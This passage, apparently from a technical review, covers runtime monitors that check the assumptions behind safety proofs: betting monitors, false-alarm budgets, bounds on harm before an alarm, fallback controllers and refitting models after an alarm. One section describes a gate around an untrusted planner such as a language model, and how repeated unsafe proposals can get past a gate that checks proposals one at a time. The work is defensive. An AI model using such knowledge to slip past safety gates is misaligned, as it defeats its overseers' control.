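The transition-wise monitor is slow because it has to learn about 26 combinations of cell and action separately, although the wind is the same everywhere. The coordinate-based monitor can combine evidence from all the cells. It divides its initial wealth equally among 300 betting rules, and the rules that do well come to hold most of the total. Its total wealth is always at least 1/300 of what the best rule would have had if it had started with all the wealth, so the monitor reaches 20 no later than that rule alone would have reached 6,000. If the rule's wealth grows at a steady rate, the monitor takes at most 2.9 times as long as the rule alone to reach 20. The monitor actually took about twice as long as the best single rule, which needed about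 175 steps.

### Errors that cancel out

The score-based monitor follows *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025), which rates a model by how well it predicts each next state. One of its ratings is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. If the model estimates a 75% chance of success, the score is 0.125 after a success and 1.125 after a slip, whichever way the agent was trying to move.

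Suppose the agent tries to move left and right equally often. Slips occur in 5% of attempts to move right and 45% of attempts to move left. The overall rate is 25%, as the model predicts, so a monitor that receives only the scores cannot detect the wind, however long it runs.

This error could easily invalidate a safety proof. The model allows the agent to drift right by at most 0.2 cells per step on average, but the real drift is 0.4. If the line ended in a cliff on the right, the agent could reach it much sooner than the proof allowed, without triggering an alarm. A monitor that recorded the direction of each move would detect that 70% of moves went right, when the model allows at most 60%.

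Henzinger and colleagues also propose a weighted version of their monitor, in which engineers give some predictions more weight than others. For example, they might give extra weight to any exit from a region that the model says the system can never leave. The weighting helps if the engineers know which errors would be dangerous.

### Results from 925 test cases

Kurečka and colleagues also compared the monitors on 23 simulated environments. Eighteen were standard benchmarks, such as communication protocols, and five were grids or lines with wind. For the standard benchmarks, they altered the model in nine ways, for example by swapping the largest and smallest probabilities in each state, and kept an unaltered version. They tested exact models and models with ranges of two widths, which gave 925 cases. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps, and the false-alarm level was 5%.

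The model was correct in 148 cases, either because it was unaltered or because its ranges still included the true probabilities. In each of these cases, fewer than 5% of runs had a false alarm.

They measured detection on the 210,221 runs in which a monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their general-purpose monitor, which divides its wealth among 300 rules and does not use coordinates, missed 5.0% of these runs. The score-based monitor missed 15.8% and the transition-wise monitor 21.5%. On the grids and lines, adding coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which the general-purpose monitor detected the error, to 5.6 times the transition-wise monitor's number.

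These miss rates exclude the hardest runs. By the paper's counts, even the monitor given the true probabilities raised no alarm for 10,000 steps in about 23,000 further runs, roughly 10% of all those with a wrong model. Many of the alterations were also crude, and engineers would probably have caught some of them before deployment.

### How good a monitor can be

Kurečka and colleagues prove that for any monitor with false-alarm level α, some betting monitor with the same level raises its alarm at least as early on every history the model allows. Engineers can therefore consider only betting monitors without delaying any alarm.

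The theorem applies if the distributions that the model allows after each history form a convex polytope (a region with flat sides, such as those set by interval limits) and the environment can use a different distribution from that region at every step. A model with an unknown but constant probability does not meet the second condition.

For example, suppose a model's only assumption is that a coin has some fixed bias. A fair bet must have an average payoff of at most 1 even if the coin always lands heads, so the payoff for heads is at most 1. The same argument applies to tails, so a betting monitor can never gain wealth. But a monitor that raises an alarm if the first six tosses alternate has a false-alarm probability of at most 1/32, whatever the bias. This monitor can detect some violations of the model that no betting monitor can. If the bias could change at every toss, an alternating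 sequence would be consistent with the model and the theorem would apply.

The theorem also proves only that a suitable sequence of bets exists. Engineers still have to find it, and any monitor needs time to collect evidence. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (Sethi, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower limit on the average time to an alarm, for tests that are certain to detect the error eventually. The limit is ln(1/α)/D minus a constant that does not depend on α. D measures how far the true probabilities are from the closest ones that the model allows, averaged over the states the system visits.

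For the windy line with 13 cells, D is about 0.024 and the main term is 124 steps, close to the 130 that the reference monitor needed. Reducing α from 5% to 0.1% would raise the main term only to 286 steps. A smaller modelling error would raise it much more. If the wind shifted the probabilities by 0.12 instead of 0.2, they would fall outside the model's ranges by 0.02 instead of 0.1, and the main term would be about 3,200 steps. The chance of harm during this delay adds to the system's failure probability.

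### Monitoring the proof's own condition

Some model errors do not affect the proof, and engineers can avoid alarms about them by monitoring only what the proof requires. Many proofs use a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. The number is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. By the reasoning behind Ville's inequality, a system that starts in a state with value 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

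Cao and colleagues monitor whether the barrier function rises on average. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues do the same for a wider class of proofs. In one experiment, they weakened a controller by 5%, which violated the proof's condition at every step. Each of the three monitors they tried raised an alarm in fewer than half of 50 runs. When they weakened the controller by 20%, all three raised an alarm in every run, with median delays of 1,349 to 2,264 observations.

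They also found that errors in different states can cancel out. In a simulated building with 8% heating loss, the condition failed in some states but held on average over the run. Two monitors that ignored which state each observation came from did not detect the problem in any of 50 runs. A monitor that gave more weight to observations from similar states detected it in all 50, after a median of 3,043 observations.

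A violation that starts late is harder to detect if the monitor has already lost money. Suppose the agent on the line always tries to move right, and for the first 100 steps there is no wind and moves succeed 75% of the time. A monitor that places the 1.1 and 0.4 bet throughout will typically have about one seven-millionth of its wealth left. If the wind then starts, the alarm will take about 420 steps instead of 67. Giacobbe and colleagues reduce this problem by reserving some of the initial wealth to start new series of bets at regular intervals. If the tenth series starts when the wind does, it will have about 0.6% of the initial wealth, enough to raise an alarm after about 180 steps.

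### What silence means

If the monitor has raised no alarm, we know only that its wealth has stayed below 1/α. The model may be correct, but it may also have an error that is too small to detect yet or that the monitor's bets cannot exploit, or the system may not have visited the states where the model is wrong.

A monitor's miss rate therefore depends on the error, as a validation test's does. If the agent always tries to move right, a monitor that uses the 1.1 and 0.4 bet has less than a 5% chance of staying silent for 200 steps when the success rate is 95%. So 200 silent steps are good evidence against that success rate, but little evidence against a success rate of 88%, at which the same monitor would usually stay silent forever. Henzinger and colleagues also caution that, without assumptions about the environment, a monitor can assess only how well the model has predicted so far.

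A barrier function's monitor can also stay silent while the system heads towards an unsafe state. Cao and colleagues do not count this as a failure, because their alarm means that the data no longer support the proof's condition and is not a prediction of harm. If the proof allows a 1% chance of harm, some runs will end in harm even though the proof is correct.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that monitors classify each condition as established, violated or unknown, and report it as unknown when the evidence is missing or outdated. It also points out that an assumption can hold when the monitor checks it and fail before the system completes its next action. For example, checking the water level once an hour cannot prevent an overflow that develops in ten minutes.

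After an alarm, the probability that the model is wrong depends on the prior, as it does after a passed test. If 10 of 1,000 deployed models are wrong and the monitors detect all 10, the 990 correct models could produce about 50 false alarms at the 5% level, in which case about five out of six alarms would be false.

### Several assumptions, several models

A proof may depend on several assumptions, such as a limit on sensor noise and a range of starting positions. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate monitor to estimate the probability that each assumption holds. Engineers adjust these estimates using earlier runs in which they know whether the assumption held. If the proof needs two assumptions, one simple way to estimate the probability that both hold is to multiply their probabilities.

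They tested this on a simulated car climbing a hill and on an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. For the car, the individual monitors' estimates differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes by 0.285 and 0.241 on average, while the product differed by 0.129. For the underwater vehicle, the product's error was 0.107, only slightly below the better single monitor's 0.111.

Small errors in the individual estimates can add up. If each estimate is off by up to 0.05, the paper's theorem allows a combined estimate of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.72, even if the assumptions meet its independence conditions. Shared causes of failure are a particular problem for backups, as with the three shut-off valves. If two sensors each work with probability 0.9, the probability that at least one works is 0.99 if they fail independently, but only 0.9 if the same fault disables both. The estimates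 also depend on earlier runs being similar to the current one. A betting monitor's limit on false alarms does not require this similarity.

Monitors can also narrow down a set of candidate models. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several models and a safety proof for each. The controller takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and it drops a model when an observation contradicts it. One version favours actions that will rule out models, so that the controller can become less cautious sooner. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) instead uses proofs that contain unknown quantities, and tightens the limits on them as data arrive.

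Fulton and Platzer's models set firm limits on how the system can move, so a single observation can rule out a model. A probabilistic model seldom makes an observation impossible, but engineers can run a separate betting monitor against each candidate model and drop the candidate when its monitor raises an alarm. As with the tests in the previous section, a true model on the list then stays on it with probability at least 1 − α. If the true model is not on the list, dropping models can make the system less safe, because the controller becomes less cautious with each removal and may end up relying on a single wrong model.

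## The failure probability of a test-and-switch system

An alarm prevents harm only if the system then does something safer. In a test-and-switch system, the main controller acts on one world model until a runtime monitor rejects it, and a fallback then takes over. Harm can come from the main controller before an alarm or from the fallback after one, so

P(harm) ≤ P(harm before an alarm) + P(alarm) × φ,

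where φ is the probability that the fallback fails once the alarm has sounded.

If the model is right, the proof limits the probability of harm before an alarm to ε, and the monitor limits the probability of an alarm to α. If the fallback fails with probability φ after taking over, the total failure probability is at most ε + αφ. With ε = 10⁻⁸, α = 0.01 and φ = 0.001, that is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times ε. Nearly all of this risk comes from false alarms that hand a safe system to a less reliable fallback. To keep the total within 2ε at the same α, the fallback could fail at most once in a million takeovers.

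If the model is wrong, neither limit holds. An alarm may be almost certain, as it should be, so in general the fallback's share is limited only by φ. Harm before the alarm is harder to limit. Giacobbe and colleagues guarantee only their monitors' false-alarm rate and assess accuracy by experiment. But if a monitor bets with likelihood ratios, the absence of an alarm also limits the harm.

### How a silent monitor limits harm

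Let P be the model and Q the true law, which gives the real probabilities of what happens next after each history. We assume for now that the monitor has access to Q. Its wealth is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the history under Q divided by its probability under P, and it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. The controller chooses actions by the same rule under P and Q, so the probabilities of its actions cancel out of the ratio.

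Let ρ be a number such that, after any history, harm in the next step is at most ρ times as likely under Q as under P. The bound then follows in four steps.

1. Take any history without an alarm. Its likelihood ratio is below 1/α, so its probability under Q is less than 1/α times its probability under P.
2. Suppose harm follows in the next step. Q makes this at most ρ times as likely as P does.
3. Multiply the two. The history followed by harm is at most ρ/α times as likely under Q as under P.
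4. Add up all such histories. Under P, their total probability is at most ε, because the proof covers them all.

Therefore

Q(harm before an alarm) ≤ ρε/α.

The factor ρ is necessary because the monitor learns about the last step only when the harm has already happened.

No better bound follows from these numbers alone. Suppose the water tank has a filter that clogs in the first hour with probability just over 1% in the model, but always clogs in reality. The likelihood ratio after a clog is just under 100, so a monitor with α = 0.01 raises no alarm. The tank can overflow only in the second hour, and only if the filter is clogged. Given a clog, it overflows with probability 10⁻⁶ in the model and 10⁻⁵ in reality. The total risk is therefore about 10⁻⁸ in the model and 10⁻⁵ in reality, which matches the bound ρε/α.

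The derivation is elementary and uses a technique that statisticians call a change of measure. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) applies the technique in the opposite direction to limit false alarms. A history that triggers the alarm is at most α times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) considers a more closely related case, in which a system runs in episodes and an attacker can raise the probability of harm above its normal limit and vary it from one episode to the next. Before the alarm goes off, the number of harmful episodes in t episodes can exceed the normal limit by at most about √(tL/2), plus one for the episode that triggers the alarm, where L is a logarithmic term. With L = 10 and 1,000 episodes, up to about 72 extra harmful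 episodes could occur.

That may be acceptable for minor harms, but a monitor that learns only from harm cannot prevent the first catastrophe. The test in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) has the same limitation, because it eventually finds every unsafe machine but only from the damage the machine does. The ρε/α bound is useful for catastrophes because the likelihood ratio can rise after harmless observations, such as a clogged filter.

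### Unknown alternatives and sets of models

In practice the monitor does not know Q, so it divides its initial wealth among many alternatives, as the coordinate-based monitor did with its betting rules. If Q has a share w, silence means only that the likelihood ratio for Q is below 1/(αw), and the bound becomes

Q(harm before an alarm) ≤ ρε/(αw).

The same bound holds if the proof covers a rectangular set of models, in which the environment may follow any permitted distribution after each history, regardless of which ones it followed before. Interval models are one example. Kurečka and colleagues show how to bet against such a set. After each history, the monitor finds the permitted distribution closest to the alternative's. Its payoff is the probability of the observed outcome under the alternative divided by the probability under that permitted distribution. On the windy line, moves to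 the right succeed 95% of the time and the model allows 65% to 85%, so the closest rate is 85%. The payoff is 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, for a success and 0.05/0.15, or 0.33, for a slip.

These closest distributions form a complete model, P*, with one distribution for each history. Because the set is rectangular, P* belongs to it, so the proof already bounds the probability of harm under P* by ε. The four steps then work with P* in place of P, and ρ compares the true hazard with the hazard under P*. If the set were not rectangular, P* might lie outside it, in which case the proof would not cover it.

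For example, let ε = 10⁻⁸, α = 0.01 and ρ = 10, and let the monitor divide its wealth equally among 300 alternatives, so w = 1/300. The bound on harm before an alarm is

10 × 10⁻⁸ × 100 × 300 = 0.003.

This is 300,000 times ε. Most of the increase comes from the monitor's alarm threshold, which lets the data favour Q over the model by almost 30,000 to 1 before the alarm sounds.

The figure of 0.003 is also a joint probability, the probability that the monitor stays silent and harm occurs. If silence is rare under Q, the probability of harm among the silent runs can be much higher than 0.003, just as harm can be much more likely among models that pass a validation test.

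### Choosing the false-alarm level

A lower α reduces the harm from false alarms but lets a wrong model run for longer. The table uses the numbers above and φ = 0.001.

| α | Total if the model is right | Harm before an alarm if it is wrong | Total if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 | 0.031 |
| 0.0001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 | 0.30 |
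| 0.00001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | no useful limit | no useful limit |

No row keeps the risk near 10⁻⁸ in both cases. With a prior probability π that the model is wrong, engineers can at least minimise the average of the two totals. The best choice satisfies

α² = πρε / [(1 − π)φw].

For π = 0.1, this gives α = 0.058 and an average risk of at most 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 20,000 times ε. Half of that bound comes from the fallback failing after genuine alarms, and changing α cannot reduce that half.

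False alarms also reduce a system's performance. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores monitors on safety gain (the improvement due to the monitor), residual hazard (the danger that remains) and availability cost (the loss of performance). A car that pulls over on one trip in 17 would have a high availability cost, even if every stop were safe.

### Harm without warning

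The bound requires harm to be part of the modelled process. If the model omits the cracked inlet pipe, it assigns zero probability to an overflow from a crack. The bound on that risk is then zero for any finite ρ, even though the real risk is not.

Even a finite ρ can be too large for the bound to be useful. In the example of the three shut-off valves, suppose the modelled overflow risk is 10⁻⁶ per emergency, but silt makes all three valves stick at once in 1% of emergencies. Then ρ is 10,000. For a single emergency and α = 0.01, the bound is 10,000 × 10⁻⁶ × 100 = 1, which rules nothing out. The monitor can't react in time because nothing unusual happens before the first overflow.

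*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a better monitor would not solve this. Suppose two states of a system require different decisions but produce similar observations. For any gate that decides whether the system may proceed, the probability of allowing an unsafe action plus the probability of refusing a safe one is at least 1 − *d*, where *d* is the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any set of observations.

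Silted and clean valves look identical until the first emergency, so a gate that lets the tank operate at least 99% of the time with clean valves must do the same with silted ones. Engineers could avoid this only by adding a test that tells the two apart, such as closing all three valves together before use.

The true law must also be among the monitor's alternatives. With 300 alternatives drawn at random, as in Kurečka and colleagues' experiments, an exact match is unlikely. If each outcome is at most 1% more likely under Q than under the nearest alternative, the bound grows by a factor of up to 1.01 per step. This compounds to a factor of up to about 2.7 over 100 steps and about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

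A monitor can instead average over a continuous range of alternatives. Kurečka and colleagues prove a limit on how far its wealth can fall behind that of the best alternative in the range, and this limit replaces 1/w. In a simple case with two features, each at most 1 in size, standard normal weights and a best parameter vector of length 1, their formula gives a factor of about 18 million after 1,000 steps. Their result shows that the extra delay becomes relatively small when α is very low, but here the bound on harm would exceed 1.

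### Hazard multiplied by delay

A cruder estimate multiplies the hazard per step by the average time to an alarm. The chance of harm at a given step is the probability that the system is still running without an alarm, times the hazard at that step. If the true hazard is never more than h, adding up the steps gives

Q(harm before an alarm) ≤ h × average number of steps before the alarm.

The coordinate-based monitor on the windy line took about 350 steps to raise an alarm at α = 0.05. With a hazard of one in a million per step, the risk would be at most 0.00035. The transition-wise monitor needed 2,100 steps, which would raise the limit to 0.0021.

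This estimate is much less sensitive to α than the ρε/(αw) bound is. At the growth rate of the best fixed betting rule, lowering α from 5% to 0.05% would add about 270 steps to the 350, so the estimated risk would not quite double. The bound would rise a hundredfold, because it also covers cases such as the clogged filter, where the evidence stops just short of an alarm and the danger then increases.

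However, engineers rarely know h, which describes the real world. h must also cover the worst state the system can reach before an alarm. If the hazard is zero in most states but 1% when the water is at the brim, h is 1%, and multiplying it by 350 steps gives 3.5, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Engineers could replace h with an average over the states the system visits, but they would need to know how often it visits each one under Q.

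### How often the fallback fails

φ is the probability that the fallback fails given an alarm. Alarms tend to happen in difficult conditions, so the fallback's overall test record can understate φ. Suppose a car's emergency stop fails 0.1% of the time on dry roads and 10% of the time on ice. If 5% of the tests were on ice, the overall failure rate is 0.6%. If 80% of alarms occur on ice, φ is 8%, more than 13 times the overall rate.

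Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation. For example, two rain conditions, two wind conditions and two times of day give eight situations. Their method records how much evidence supports each estimate, then weights the estimates by how often the situations occur. They tried it on a system that detects objects in road images, and found that a single failure rate hid weak spots in detecting people and also hid situations with little data. For φ, the weights should reflect how often each situation occurs when an alarm sounds.

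*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of backup methods, points out that the logic for switching between redundant systems introduces its own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms tends to neglect. An estimate of φ should therefore come from complete takeovers, including the switch, and not only from tests that start with the fallback already in control.

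### An end-to-end guarantee for a taxiing aircraft

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) proved a guarantee for a complete test-and-switch system for robots that use a neural network to interpret camera images. The network can fail in unfamiliar conditions, so a monitor checks an anomaly score and triggers a fallback that uses only the sensors that remain reliable.

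At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan with the same first action. The fallback plan must lead to a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without the camera. A drone, for example, might land in a field. If an alarm sounds at the next step, the robot follows the fallback plan it already has.

In a simulated flight across a busy road, one controller slowed the drone down until it had found a fallback plan that would take the drone to the far side. Another controller, which searched for a fallback only after the drone's vision failed, crash-landed the drone on the road. The fallback's failure probability therefore depends partly on what the main controller does before the alarm.

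The theorem concerns perception faults, which are errors too large for the normal plan to tolerate. It states that the robot stays within its safety limits for the whole run with probability at least

1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − TV.

Here δ is the share of faults that engineers are willing to miss. They record runs in which they know the true state and note the anomaly score at the first fault in each. The monitor raises an alarm when a new score exceeds a threshold set from these scores and δ. With 99 recorded faults and δ = 9%, for example, the threshold is the ninth lowest recorded score.

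The term 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of recorded faults, accounts for the finite sample. With 99 recorded faults, this term is 1% and the total allowance for missed faults is 10%. The allowance applies to the average over possible calibration records and new runs, so a monitor calibrated on an unlucky record can miss a larger share of faults.

TV is the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions of the state, the estimate and the anomaly score at the first fault. It is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. If the calibration runs included rain but the robot later meets snow, TV could be large. Sinha and colleagues note that bounding it tightly requires further assumptions. TV is zero if the environments follow the same distribution and the engineers record the calibration runs with the same controller, using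 the true state to trigger the fallback.

In the proof, the robot is certain to stay safe if no fault occurs before an alarm, because its plans allow for all disturbances within known limits. It can therefore become unsafe only if a fault occurs and the monitor misses it. The probability of this is the probability of a fault times the probability that the monitor misses a fault when one occurs, and the theorem uses only the second factor.

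In the notation above, this amounts to setting ε and φ to zero, so all the risk comes from missed faults. This requires assuming that the engineers know how the robot moves, that disturbances stay within known limits, and that the fallback's sensors are accurate.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator. They trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. A third of the test conditions included problems such as darkness, rain or snow. In 20 earlier runs where it began to rain and there was no fallback, the aircraft left the runway every time.

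The monitor was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. The share of missed faults stayed below the theoretical limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms at risk levels down to 5%. At a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs with an alarm, the aircraft would have failed if it had continued.

These were good results for 100 calibration runs, but the method needs too many recorded faults to certify very small risks. A permitted risk of 5% requires at least 20 recorded faults, and one of 10⁻⁸ would require about 100 million. Engineers could get a lower figure by multiplying the monitor's miss rate by the probability of a fault. If faults occur in one run in a million and the monitor misses 10% of them, the risk is 10⁻⁷, but the engineers would need evidence that faults are that rare.

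The theorem accounts for a change in the world by adding a total variation distance to the risk, so a distance of 0.01 adds one percentage point, however small the rest of the risk is. The likelihood-ratio bound, ρε/(αw), multiplies ε by ρ instead, so a stronger proof can still reduce it, but this bound requires a finite ρ and a list of alternatives.

### Newer bounds for imperfect monitors

Wan and colleagues' main result covers systems in which an untrusted planner, such as a language model, proposes actions. At each step, a gate certifies a set of actions, and the fallback takes over if the planner proposes anything else. Let aₜ be the largest probability that the set at step t contains an unsafe action, and η the remaining risk in the safety proof for the gate and fallback. Over T steps, the probability of breaking the safety specification is at most

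a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T + η.

This holds for any planner, even an adversarial one, and engineers can replace the planner during a run without changing the bound.

The gate has to certify a set of actions because testing proposals one at a time has the same flaw as testing many candidate models and keeping one that passes. If the gate wrongly admits each unsafe action 5% of the time and its errors are independent, a planner that proposes up to 50 unsafe actions in turn has a 92% chance of getting one through. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst-case probability of executing an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action. The guarantee has to hold for every possible choice at once, as it does for Berk and colleagues' confidence intervals.

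The sum can be hard to keep small over a long run. To keep it below 10⁻⁸ over 10,000 steps, the average aₜ must be below 10⁻¹². Wan and colleagues therefore also offer a version with a confidence region for the system's state that holds throughout the run. If the gate admits only actions that are safe in every state in that region, its risk is the probability that the region ever excludes the true state, however many steps there are. But this probability must be correct in the real world, and if it depends on a wrong model of the sensors, the total can be wrong too.

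Other recent methods verify the monitor itself. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) checks whether a monitor can miss any dangerous sequence of observations up to a given length. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which the monitor receives only noisy signs of the system's true state. A monitor that passes detects every sequence up to that length that the model classifies as dangerous, but a wrong model may classify dangerous sequences as safe.

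*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) points out that even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk, because its observations do not fully reveal the system's state. It proposes "cautious" monitors, whose risk estimates are at least as high as the ideal monitor's. These miss fewer dangers but raise more alarms.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose a monitor that rechecks the conditions of a safety proof during operation, over the region the system could soon reach. This gives the fallback some time to act before the system enters a region where the proof fails. Such a monitor could reduce harm before an alarm, but it still relies on a model to predict which states the system could soon reach.

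### Test-and-switch or a proof for every model

Engineers should prove that the main controller is safe under every alternative if they can. In the example with 300 alternatives, if the risk is at most 10⁻⁸ under the original model and under each alternative, then the real risk is at most 10⁻⁸ whichever of them is true. This bound is 300,000 times lower than the limit of 0.003, and proving it requires no monitor, fallback or value for ρ.

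If the controller would cause harm with probability 5% under one of the 300 alternatives, a proof that covers all of them cannot certify a risk below 5%. To certify a lower risk, the engineers must make the controller more cautious or collect data that rule out the dangerous alternative. With test-and-switch, they can keep the original controller and limit the risk to 0.4%, including the risk from the fallback, provided that the conditions for the bound hold.

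Using data to rule out models brings back a risk of error, because the tests may reject the true model. If they do so with probability up to 0.01, a proof covering the remaining models limits the failure probability to about 1%, compared with 0.4% for test-and-switch. So a proof for a smaller set of models is not automatically safer than test-and-switch.

While the evidence is unclear, a test-and-switch controller relies on the favourable model until the data reject it, whereas a controller with a proof for the whole set must allow for a dangerous alternative that the data have not yet rejected. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail takes the second approach, so it can block an action before any sign of danger appears, if one of its plausible theories predicts the harm.

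This suggests that engineers can include alternatives that cause sudden harm, such as silted valves, in the set that the proof covers, and leave those with clear early signs to the monitor. The ρε/(αw) bound allows this combination if the set is rectangular. For the tank, engineers would raise the permitted probability that all three valves stick at once from 10⁻⁶ to 1%, so that silt no longer makes an overflow more likely than the set allows.

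Widening the set does not by itself make the tank safer. It reduces ρ from 10,000 to 1, but for a single emergency it also raises ε from 10⁻⁶ to 1%, so ρε stays the same. The engineers gain only if they also change the design, for example by adding an overflow pipe that works when all three valves stick, and can then prove a small ε for the wider set.

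## Issuing a new proof after an alarm

After an alarm, the fallback controls the system, but the operator will usually want the main controller back. Engineers then fit a new world model to the recorded data, and the verifier computes a new ε. Refitting also introduces selection, because the engineers refit the model only when its predictions look bad, and the data they use end at that moment.

### Why data up to an alarm mislead

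Suppose the agent on the windy line always tries to move right, and the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1.1 after each success and by 0.4 after each slip. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. This can happen only if more than 90.6% of the moves so far have succeeded, because at any lower share the monitor has less wealth than it started with. The earliest possible alarm comes after 32 successes in a row. If the true success rate is 85%, as the old model says, any alarm is false, but every record that ends in an alarm still shows a success rate above 90.6%. A model fitted to that record would underestimate the chance of slipping left, which is dangerous if the cliff is on that side.

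*On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) proves a general version of this. If a test stops when a sample mean crosses an upper boundary, the sample mean is, on average, too high in runs that cross and too low in runs that reach the time limit without crossing. Medical trials have the same problem. According to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022), trials that stop early because a treatment seems to work can substantially overstate its effect, and the bias is worse in smaller trials.

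Engineers can allow for the stopping rule by using a confidence sequence, which stays valid at every step, as Kueffner and colleagues' intervals do. After 32 successes in a row, the ordinary 95% lower bound on the success rate is 91%. The bound from a standard confidence sequence, which weights all possible rates equally in advance, is 82%.

The record may also mix data from before and after the change. If the wind starts after 100 calm steps, the alarm sounds about 420 steps later. By then, about 91% of all the moves have succeeded, although the rate was 75% before the wind started and 95% after it started. To fit a model of current conditions, the engineers need to know when the change happened.

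### Dating the change

*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) shows how to construct a confidence set for the time of a change using only the data up to the alarm. The method works with any detector that engineers can run on simulated data.

They first prove that ordinary coverage is impossible for many detectors. A set constructed at the alarm can contain only times up to the alarm, so it must miss any change that happens after a false alarm. The probability that the set contains a change at step T is therefore at most the probability of reaching step T without a false alarm. If the detector is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, this probability falls towards zero as T increases, so no method can guarantee 95% coverage for every T.

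Engineers may still prefer such a detector because it can react quickly no matter how late the change comes. CUSUM, a classic example, measures evidence from whichever starting point makes the case for a change strongest, so a long calm period does not offset later evidence of a change.

Coverage of 1 − α is achievable among true detections, meaning runs in which the alarm comes at or after the change. The engineers test each candidate time t at level α × u(t), where u(t) is the probability that the detector reaches step t without an alarm if nothing has changed. They keep the times that the test does not reject.

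For example, suppose α = 0.05 and u(t) = 1/2, so half of all runs reach t. If the test wrongly rejected the true time in 5% of all runs, all of those errors would occur in the half that reached t, making the error rate there 10%. The engineers must therefore test t at 2.5% to keep that rate at 5%. For a CUSUM detector that raises a false alarm every 10,000 steps on average, u(t) falls to one half at about step 6,900.

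The test uses likelihood ratios. If t is too late, the observations just before it will look like they came from the new conditions, and if t is too early, those just after it will look like they came from the old ones. The engineers reject t if the likelihood ratio in either direction reaches 2/(α × u(t)), where the 2 accounts for testing in both directions. The threshold is 40 when u(t) is 1 and 80 when it is one half. With success rates of 75% before the wind and 95% after it, 16 successes in a row just before t are enough to reject it at a threshold of 40, and 19 are enough at 80.

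The engineers can estimate u(t) by running the detector on data simulated from the old model. This is simplest if that model gives a single distribution. For a set of models, Saha and Ramdas's method requires one member under which false alarms come soonest. Their basic method also assumes independent observations, but a slower simulation-based version allows dependence.

In one of their simulations, the mean of normally distributed data rose from −0.25 to 0.25 at observation 500. The 90% confidence set contained the true time of the change in 90.2% of the runs with a true detection but in only 54.6% of all runs, because false alarms had ended about 40% of the runs before the change.

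The correction is much smaller for Kurečka and colleagues' monitors, which limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. At a limit of 5%, u(t) never falls below 0.95, so the threshold rises by at most about 5%. This limit also makes ordinary coverage possible. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, show that ordinary coverage is at least (1 − α)(1 − ζ), where ζ is the limit on false alarms, or at least 90.25% when α and ζ are both 5%. Their newer method does not require engineers to specify the old or new distribution, but it assumes that the order of observations within each period carries no information. Hourly water levels would violate this assumption because each depends on the level an hour earlier.

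Methods designed for a fixed amount of data do not work when an alarm sounds, because the data determine when it sounds and therefore how many observations there are. These methods can suit a log of fixed length that engineers review later. *Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests* (2026) describes one that remains valid when applied only to logs in which a detector has reported a change.

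### Fitting the new model

Saha and Ramdas warn that if engineers fit the new model to everything after the latest plausible time of the change, an ordinary confidence interval from those data has no valid guarantee, because the data determine both where the sample starts and where it ends. They instead calculate a separate interval for each plausible time t, using the data from t to the alarm. Each interval comes from a confidence sequence with error level η × u(t), and the engineers report the union of all the intervals. Among true detections, the union contains the new parameter with probability at least 1 − α − η. With α and η both at 2.5%, that probability is at least 95%.

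The engineers can use this union as the range in an interval model, and the verifier can prove a bound that holds throughout that range. But a fast alarm leaves little data. If there are only 67 steps between the change and the alarm, with no harmful failures, even the ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.4% per step. A small ε will therefore usually require more data, which the engineers can collect on a test rig or while the fallback is in control. If observations are independent, the alarm causes no selection bias in those collected after it. However, a cautious fallback may never visit the states that the main controller needs.

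The guarantee also does not cover false alarms. After a false alarm, the engineers may replace a correct model with a worse one, so it makes sense to keep the old model as a candidate and retest it on the new data.

### Dividing a false-alarm budget

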